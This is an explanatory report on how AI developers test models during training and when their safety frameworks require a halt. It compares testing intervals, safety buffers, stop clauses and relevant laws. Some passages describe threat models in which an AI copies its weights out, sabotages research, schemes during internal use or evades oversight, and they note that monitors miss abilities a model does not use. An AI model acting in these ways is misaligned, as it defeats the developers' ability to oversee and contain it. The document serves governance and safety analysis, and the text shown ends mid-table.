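# Testing AI models during training and deciding when to halt a run

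## How a frontier model is trained, and where a test or a stop can come

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models that developers can currently build. Training one takes months, and its abilities grow during that time, so it can acquire a dangerous ability before training ends. With this in mind, some developers have published safety frameworks in which they list the abilities that worry them most, promise to test for them, and set out the safeguards they must have before going further.

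The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 proposal from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. METR proposed that a developer pause scaling up if tests found a danger its protections could not handle, and resume only once they could. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and eight of them included conditions for halting development.

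A development halt means stopping or postponing training itself, which is different from finishing a model and then withholding it from users. Withholding is easier to picture because the company has a finished model to release or not, whereas training has no single comparable decision point.

### From pretraining to release

After collecting and cleaning its data, the developer begins training the model with a stage called pretraining. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in following instructions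 or carrying out tasks.

A developer can test a model before pretraining ends because the training software periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state partway through. Engineers can test a checkpoint while the run continues, and in practice this is what a test "during training" means. They can also resume from a checkpoint after a pause, or return to it and discard everything that came later.

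Such a test is limited because the copy is unfinished. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a model in mid-training may do badly on a test because it has not yet gone through slow or expensive later stages, or because its performance does not rise in proportion to the computing power spent so far. Anthropic's answer was to fine-tune the checkpoint, which means training it briefly on chosen material, and to test the result, so a serious test in the middle of a run requires a small additional training job.

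Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from selected examples. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, it attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check of whether a proof or a piece of code is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications, so this stage has more natural places to stop than pretraining does.

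Post-training has also grown in importance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of the computing power used in pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, but cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use. A testing schedule that covers only pretraining now misses much of the growth in ability.

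Before a model is used for work, developers usually add scaffolding, software that lets it plan, pursue goals and act on a computer. The first users are normally the company's own staff. Using a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research, before or without public release is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what is known about how long this lasts. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Outside testers had about three weeks with GPT-5, though the company may have been using it internally for longer. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

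Staff can use an early snapshot of a model while colleagues are still training the next one, so internal deployment overlaps with development. Internal models may also have access to more systems than public ones. Delaney and colleagues describe how they often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code, and how some variants lack the safety filters that a public version would carry. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that nobody outside the company can object to how these models are used. Internal use therefore generates none of the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix a released product.

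Release is the last stage. The company may offer access through its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. Tests are simplest to schedule at this point because the model is not changing, and most testing has traditionally happened then. Some development continues after release, as companies fine-tune their models and connect them to new tools.

The effect of a stop depends on where in the process it comes. A company that ends internal use of a model, or public access through its servers, ends the risks of that use. Stopping a training run does less, because the weights still exist and without strong security somebody may steal them, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out in a footnote. A halt keeps the model from becoming more capable but doesn't remove the abilities already in the last checkpoint.

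### Measuring how far a run has come

A developer that tests at intervals can measure those intervals in calendar time or in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip working at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, which would take that chip about 53,000 weeks.

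A count of operations misses better methods, however. Developers keep finding algorithms and data that get more ability out of the same hardware, and a run twice as efficient ought to count as twice as large. Effective compute is training compute adjusted in this way. Suppose a developer spends three times as many operations on a new model as on its last one, and its new methods are three times as efficient:

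3 (hardware compute) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 9 (effective compute)

With the old methods, the developer would have needed nine times the operations to reach the same performance. If its framework calls for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, this run needs one before it finishes, even though the hardware count has only tripled and would not have triggered a test by itself. An increase in effective compute differs from an increase in model size. Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* roughly equates six times the effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

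The example takes the efficiency gain as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it by choosing a measure of performance and working out how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result. Anthropic's first policy suggested using the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) proposed a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the choice of measure an open research question. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between loss and tests of ability. Loss improves smoothly as compute grows but may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Tests of ability are more closely related to the risk, but they are harder to run and their scores can jump unexpectedly. Researchers had not agreed on which measure to use, or on when in a model's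 life to take it.

Effective compute is least suited to measuring post-training. In 2025 Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining. It had no metric for later fine-tuning, better prompting and better scaffolding, so it treated six months of accumulated improvements as reason enough for new tests. An evaluation interval, which is how far a model may develop between two rounds of dangerous-capability tests, can therefore be set as an increase in effective compute, such as fourfold or sixfold, as a number of months, or as both.

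### Tests, thresholds and the room between them

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm. To test for autonomy, Anthropic in 2023 listed basic abilities that a model would need to gather resources and survive outside the company's control. It treated a 50% success rate across tasks testing these abilities as an early sign that the model could replicate itself. Testers can start with quick tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and move to long practical tasks only if the model does well.

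The score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model may refuse a task that it could perform, or fail because it lacks a tool. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what better prompting, tools or further training could draw out. To narrow it, Anthropic committed in 2025 to test versions without safety training and to allow for expert prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. It hoped to complete a full round, including the decision that followed, within about a month. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI regards any single attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer can therefore learn more from a high score than from a low one, which could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the testers failed to find it.

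The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI has a lower tier, High, and an upper tier, Critical. For a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and safeguards before deployment. For one that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

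Testing for the threshold itself would be risky, because training continues between tests. Overshoot means training past a capability threshold before any test has shown that the model reached it. In 2023, Anthropic gave practical reasons why this could happen: developers train models in discrete sizes, testing mid-run takes effort, and meaningful tests are slow because they probably require fine-tuning.

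Developers therefore aim to react early. An alert threshold is a lower test result, set so that a model reaches it before the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers a response. Google DeepMind, in the February 2025 version of its framework, set the alert to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic did something similar for AI research. As long as a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company considered both of its thresholds for automated research ruled out. Once a model could, tests for the thresholds themselves would begin. (Anthropic called this intermediate level a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with saved copies.)

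The safety buffer is the gap in effective compute between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. It allows for growth that happens before testers can detect it. A model may pass a test and cross the alert threshold the next day. Training then continues for nearly a whole interval before the next test, and may continue while the testers analyze the results. For that reason, Anthropic made its first buffer larger than its interval. A buffer also has to allow for abilities that the testers failed to draw out. Choosing its size assumes that developers can estimate roughly how much effective compute separates one level of ability from another.

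Most of these definitions come from documents that the companies have since rewritten. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added another kind of capability level in April 2026, and the company has updated its announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) to describe the new version.

### Why autonomy makes the timing matter

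A test just before release can still prevent misuse by outsiders, who generally have to wait for access to the model. Autonomy-relevant capabilities, such as automating AI research, acquiring resources or evading oversight, matter for harm by the model itself, which can happen before release. METR argued in 2025 that an AI agent in internal use might sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company's hardware or win over human supporters, and that some of this could happen while the developer was still training it. Withholding release would then be too late. Anthropic's first policy had already distinguished "deployment risks", which arise from active use, from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing a model and include its escape during internal use. Containment risks were to govern when the company could train a model or continue training it. Misuse can also happen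 before release, because an employee can abuse an unreleased model and a thief can steal one, but access controls and security against theft address much of that risk. METR asked for tests before widespread internal use at the very least. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) likewise urged companies to test a model for scheming, in which it covertly pursues aims of its own, before putting it to internal use. Catching a model that misbehaves during training itself requires even earlier tests.

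That leaves two questions. Can periodic tests catch an autonomy-relevant capability before a run passes the threshold? And if a test finds warning signs halfway through, what does stopping the run involve?

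## What the written rules say about when to test and when to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a numerical interval between evaluations. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in effective compute in September 2023, OpenAI chose a twofold increase that December, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold increase in May 2024. All three later removed the number and rewrote their rules on stopping, so a company's promised response to a worrying test result depends on which version of its rules was in force at the time.

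### The first intervals

Anthropic's first policy required staff to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to cover improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company set the safety buffer at sixfold. The only reason it gave was that a buffer larger than the testing interval would let training continue safely during the tests. It did not explain why it chose a fourfold interval. For more dangerous models, it expected that it might have to test at every doubling or enlarge the buffer.

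The tests checked for signs of the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic based these levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to have stronger security before it trained such a model.

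When a test came back positive, training could continue only if the security for the next level was ready. Otherwise Anthropic would pause the run and investigate. What happened next depended on what the investigation found:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near the next level, staff would write new tests and amend the policy before training resumed.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
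- If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to the weights at once. The chief executive, the head of security and others would then meet to decide whether to delete them. After a post-mortem, the company would change its policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often.

The test result triggered the initial pause automatically, so no executive had to be persuaded. To end the pause by declaring the test too strict, Anthropic had to change its published policy, which required its board's approval. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. The one exception was that if somebody such as a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening its own limits substantially after consulting governments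 and making its case in public.

OpenAI set a tighter interval three months later in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It promised to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would test before, during and after training, and staff would examine checkpoints periodically during a run. OpenAI did not explain why it chose a factor of two, and it gave no figure for a buffer. It relied on forecasts for early warning. A dedicated team would report monthly to the company's leaders and board, including on any risk that looked likely to rise, because measures such as tighter security take time to build.

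The framework had four risk levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI could keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was no higher than "high". On autonomy, a model would be critical if it could do any one of three things:

- survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction
- copy itself out through the company's existing security
- carry out AI research with no human help, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of training

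In OpenAI's imaginary example of the stop rule, its staff discover a much better way of prompting models, and they now project that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once training finishes. The company stops training that model until it has safeguards that would hold the risk at "high" or below, and security against anyone who might now want to steal it. A forecast could therefore halt a run before any test had found the dangerous ability. Work to make the model safer could continue. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort that it might need.

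Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had the longest interval and the most tentative wording. The company was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It gave no figure for the buffer but promised to design its early-warning tests to leave an adequate one. If a model reached the alert threshold before the right safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other steps instead, such as designing more precise tests.

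### How the numbers came out

Anthropic was the first to loosen its schedule. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the factor of four but doubled the calendar limit to six months. It also changed how the factor of four was used. Staff would "routinely" carry out a preliminary assessment, comparing a model with the last one to go through full testing. Another full round would follow if the model had four times the effective compute of the earlier one, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Below those limits, no further testing was necessary unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, ordered it.

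This version omits the earlier wording about fourfold jumps in the middle of a run, and "routinely" sets no date. Anthropic planned to track effective compute throughout pretraining, so its staff could have noticed such a jump promptly, but the text did not require them to stop and test at that point.

Anthropic said it lengthened the calendar limit because testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. According to the review that led to the change, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company had completed its latest round of tests three days late and believed the extra time had produced better tests. It had also failed to design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not support confident predictions about any buffer.

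Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it had found that it couldn't measure one, not because it had concluded that a buffer was unnecessary. It relied instead on informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

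The new version was stricter in one respect. Under the first policy, a model stayed at its existing level unless it triggered a test, while the second required Anthropic to make a positive case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

The stop clause also worked differently. If a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would first look for an interim measure that was just as safe, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it found none, it would delete the weights. Until it could provide ASL-3 protection, it would not train any model of equal or greater capability. Staff would compare the effective compute of each pretraining run with that of the model that had crossed the threshold, and would pause the run if it reached the same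 level.

If a finished model turned out to need ASL-3 security while its successor was already in training, the successor could be trained only until it matched the finished model. Training could resume once Anthropic had put the ASL-3 security standard in place and established that it was sufficient for the new model. Safeguards against misuse by customers were required only for deployment. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

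The same revision changed which kinds of autonomy could stop a run. In 2023, early signs of self-replication were enough to stop one. From October 2024, a comparable level of ability led only to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought it required ASL-3 protection. Automated AI research replaced it as a threshold. Anthropic split this threshold into two levels in March 2025 but kept the fourfold and six-month figures until 2026.

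OpenAI removed its testing interval in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which does not specify how much compute can grow or how many months can pass between tests. Testing depends mainly on deployment. It applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release, to any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it, and to significant changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. OpenAI will test a model still in development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, in which case the company will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test.

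OpenAI gave no reason for dropping the twofold rule, and none of the twelve entries in its change log mentions it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says that advances in reasoning can give models new abilities with less training than before, and that it needs tests it can run quickly because it now releases models more often. Both points would make a compute trigger less useful, though OpenAI did not draw that conclusion.

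The stop clause, however, became more explicit. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, so it has to put the standard into effect before resuming, although "specified" alone would only require writing it down.

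The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate still decides but need not wait for them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it acknowledges the change publicly, and that it remains more protective than the other company.

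Only part of what the 2023 version counted as autonomy can now trigger a halt. Self-replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has set no threshold for. AI self-improvement has two indicators at the Critical level. One is an agent that is better than any human research scientist. The other is a model that speeds up AI progress for several months, so that a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks).

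*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that both indicators come too late and are not measurable, and that the clause has a built-in way out. It proposes halting instead once an independent body judges, using METR's measure, that models can complete half the time tasks that would take a person two months. The objection about timing is strongest for the indicator based on speed. At one generation every four weeks, a company that waited three months for confirmation would build about three new generations in the meantime. An agent that surpassed human researchers might be noticed sooner, but only if OpenAI had a test that could recognize it.

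Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, no longer included the sixfold figure. The company instead promised to test its most powerful models regularly and relied on alert thresholds to provide warning between rounds. It could test more often if rapid progress made the buffer provided by those thresholds inadequate. The buffer's size and the testing interval therefore depended on each other, and the company fixed neither. If a model reached an alert threshold and the available safeguards were insufficient, the response plan, which the company's internal safety councils would review, could include pausing development until adequate safeguards were ready.

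Version 3, in September 2025, did not restore the number. Its main change to timing was that DeepMind's safety reviews, which had applied to external launches, now also covered large-scale internal use of models that reached the critical levels for automated AI research.

### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic kept its testing interval until 24 February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. The policy was therefore becoming hard to apply, because it obliged the company to prove that a model was safely below a threshold.

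Anthropic's new policy has no compute interval or numerical buffer. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic describes its effective-compute measure only to explain what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

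Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that the company has found to pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. They always cover internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes test results, safeguards, and the company's reasons for believing that the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

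Because an important model could appear between two reports, Anthropic has added a shorter deadline. It must publish an analysis of an internally deployed model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already analyzed in public. The policy has no time limit for making that determination. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company made the determination on 1 April, the analysis would be due by 1 May, after two months of use. The 30-day rule does not apply to a model that is still in training and not yet in use.

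These deadlines are for publishing, and missing one does not stop a run. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot halt training.

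The remaining promises to delay development are in Appendix A, and they concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation, and that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration, would also count. Anthropic promises a delay in two situations:

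- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or is about to have one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

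In a third situation, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up in that case, but not necessarily to delay.

Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Neither promise covers the case that has most concerned people who worry about a race, in which one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and its competitors are not all careful. A delay that began because Anthropic was ahead could also end because a competitor caught up, even if Anthropic's own safeguards had not improved. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July text it says that it would "strongly consider"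 doing so in cases outside the appendix.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. A footnote in its 2024 policy had already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

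The main criticism of the new promise to pause is that it lapses when competitors are racing, which is when such a promise matters most. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that it should not count the risks from other companies' models when assessing its own, because counting them would encourage a race to the bottom. The older rule was clearer and easier for outsiders to check. Whether it would also have made the world safer depends on what competitors do when one company stops, which no one can tell from the text of a policy.

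### New conditions for reinforcement learning runs

While Anthropic was moving away from fixed triggers, OpenAI began to add a different kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that monitors models while they train. It applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

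A rule of this kind has no gap between rounds of tests, because the first stage of the monitoring runs on every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model produces. But it responds to what a model does, so a dangerous ability that the model had acquired but not used would not trigger it. Capability thresholds cover what a model could do, so OpenAI would still need capability tests to find such an ability.

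OpenAI went further in September, after designating Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, a decision it announced in *Path to Astra*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If it does so, the company would have to justify continuing at some point in each RL run, regardless of how much effective compute had grown.

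OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise organizes safeguards by stage. Models stay in isolated environments during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and have protections against misuse once they are available outside the company.

The following table compares the main versions of the three frameworks.

| Developer and version | Date | Compute interval | Time interval | Stated buffer | Stop clause |
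|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 | September 2023 | 4×, including mid-run | 3 months | 6× | Pause if a test is positive and security for the next level is not ready |
| OpenAI, beta | December 2023 | 2× | None for tests; monthly risk reports | No figure | No further development while risk after safeguards is "critical" |
| Google DeepMind, 1 | May 2024 | 6× (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | No figure | Hold development or deployment, or take other steps |
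| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to February 2026 | 4×, checked "routinely" | 6 months of improvements | Removed | Pause a run that draws level with a model whose required security is missing |
| Google DeepMind, 2 | February 2025 | None | None | No figure | A hold is one possible response |
| OpenAI, 2 | April 2025 | None | None | None | Halt at Critical until suitable safeguards exist |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 | From February 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None | Delay promised in two situations that depend on competitors |

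### What the law requires

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The European and Californian rules adopt the idea of testing before release and during development, but neither contains a number like Anthropic's four or OpenAI's two.

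In the EU, the most detailed provisions are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the European market. It must also run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The developer chooses these points, and must describe and justify its choice in its own framework. It can define them by criteria such as time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. A fourfold increase in effective compute, the end of pretraining and the start of internal use would all be acceptable kinds of trigger.

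The chapter's counterpart to the safety buffer is a safety margin, which a signatory must leave when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty, including a possible elicitation gap. The signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. The developer judges whether the risks are acceptable, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office.

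The AI Act separately requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Because companies plan their largest runs in advance, this duty can apply during training or before it begins. It does not require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities at that point.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers training in less detail. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's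 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

That is a reporting interval, much like the one for Anthropic's Risk Reports. The law does not set how often developers must test a model during training, or require them to halt a run when a test goes badly. But a developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

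The framework that is enforceable under SB 53 may not be a developer's best-known one. Anthropic has separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework written for EU law. A promise in a voluntary safety policy therefore becomes enforceable under SB 53 only if the developer also includes it in the framework it publishes to comply with that law. If a company included a fourfold testing interval there, it would be legally required to follow it until it changed the text.

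## The arithmetic of intervals and safety buffers

In its first policy, Anthropic combined a fourfold testing interval with a sixfold safety buffer and explained only that the buffer should be larger than the interval. How much larger it has to be depends on how much a model grows during testing and how much of its ability the tests miss.

### When an interval is short enough

Suppose a model will reach the alert threshold at 100 units of effective compute and the capability threshold at 600. The safety buffer is the ratio of the two, which is six. The developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and one test comes at 99 units. The model is just short of the alert threshold, so training continues. At the next test, at 396 units, the model has passed the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, so the developer gets the warning in time.

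That assumes perfect tests with instant results. If training continues during the tests and the model's effective compute grows by 20% before anyone reads the results, the warning comes at 475 units. Tests also miss some of what a model can do. Suppose better prompting and tools would raise the scores as much as a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute. A model at 149 units then scores as if it were at 99, and nobody notices that it has passed the alert threshold. The next test comes at 596 units and the warning at 715, after the model has crossed the capability threshold.

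The calculation has four factors:

- k is the evaluation interval (4 in the example).
- b is the safety buffer (6).
- e is the elicitation gap, measured as the growth in effective compute that would improve the scores as much as better elicitation would (1.5).
- d is the growth in effective compute while staff run the tests and read the results (1.2).

Let A be the effective compute at which a model reaches the alert threshold if the tests draw out everything it can do. The capability threshold is then at b × A. Because of the elicitation gap, the tests do not set off the alert until e × A. In the worst case, a test comes just before that point, so the next one comes at k × e × A and its results arrive at k × e × d × A. The developer avoids overshoot if this last figure is no larger than b × A, or, dividing both sides by A, if:

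b ≥ k × e × d

A developer can reduce d to 1 by pausing the run during tests. If the tests also miss nothing, e is 1 and a buffer equal to the interval is just enough. In every other case the buffer has to be larger.

A developer whose buffer is too small may still avoid overshooting if a test happens to come early enough. If a test is equally likely to fall at any point on a logarithmic scale between e × A and k × e × A, the chance of overshoot is log(k × e × d ÷ b) ÷ log k, as long as the buffer is too small but at least as large as e × d. The chance is about 13% in the example, and about a third with a sixfold interval and everything else unchanged.

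The inequality also assumes that abilities rise reasonably smoothly with effective compute. Its factors are amounts of effective compute, but the two thresholds are levels of ability, and a developer can't convert one into the other without that assumption. If an ability stays near zero and then jumps, the alert and danger thresholds may be much closer together in compute than the developer believes.

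### What the published numbers allowed

Anthropic's numbers left a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for e and d together. If better elicitation was equivalent to a 1.25-fold increase, a run could grow by another 20% during the tests, but at 1.5-fold the company would have had to pause training for the whole round of tests.

Anthropic wanted the margin to let training continue during tests and to help make up for the weaknesses of unfinished models. For more dangerous models, Anthropic considered fully fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, which would reduce e but probably increase d.

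The policy limited which improvements counted. A model qualified for the next safety level if it could do something dangerous either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost, using the best techniques the company knew of. So e was the gap between what the tests found and what that much extra work could have found. It excluded gains from techniques that nobody had invented yet. Those gains can matter, because a test that captured none of the 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cited would miss far more than a margin of 1.5 could cover.

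Anthropic's staff were not free to exceed the sixfold buffer. After an investigation, they were to replace overly cautious tests, meaning those that created a larger buffer.

A footnote in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework quantifies the "adequate" buffer promised in the main text. The company would design tests that it was confident would trigger the alert before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Its testing intervals were the same, which left no margin.

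On a more generous reading of the footnote, Google DeepMind was confident that its tests would go off that early as its staff actually ran them. If it was right, it had already allowed for the elicitation gap, and e is 1. Even then, d also has to be 1, which means the company would have had to pause each run during testing or start each round of tests early enough to have results by the time the sixfold increase was complete.

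OpenAI's 2023 framework set a twofold interval between tests but gave no figure for the safety buffer, so outsiders could not check whether the interval was short enough. A threefold buffer would have given it the same margin as Anthropic's.

Anthropic's second policy kept the factor of four but had no buffer to compare it with. The factor also did not count post-training improvements, which had their own six-month limit. If nearly six months of those improvements were equivalent to a doubling, a model could approach an eightfold increase between full rounds of tests without exceeding either limit. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the change, called for a full assessment at least every six months, regardless of the estimates of progress.

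### A 100-day run

If a 100-day run proceeds at constant speed and ends at ten times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested, it matches that model's effective compute on day 10 and reaches four times that level on day 40. Testing at every fourfold increase would therefore give one test during the run, on day 40, since the next would not be due until day 160. Testing at every sixfold increase would also give one, on day 60, and testing at every twofold increase would give three, on days 20, 40 and 80. Whatever the interval, the developer would also test the finished model on day 100.

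Now suppose the model crosses a capability threshold on day 50. The table shows when a developer with perfect, instant tests would notice, first with no buffer and then with a twofold buffer, in which case the model reaches the alert threshold on day 25.

| Interval | Tests during the run | First warning, no buffer | First warning, twofold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Days 20, 40 and 80 | Day 80 (30 days late) | Day 40 (10 days early) |
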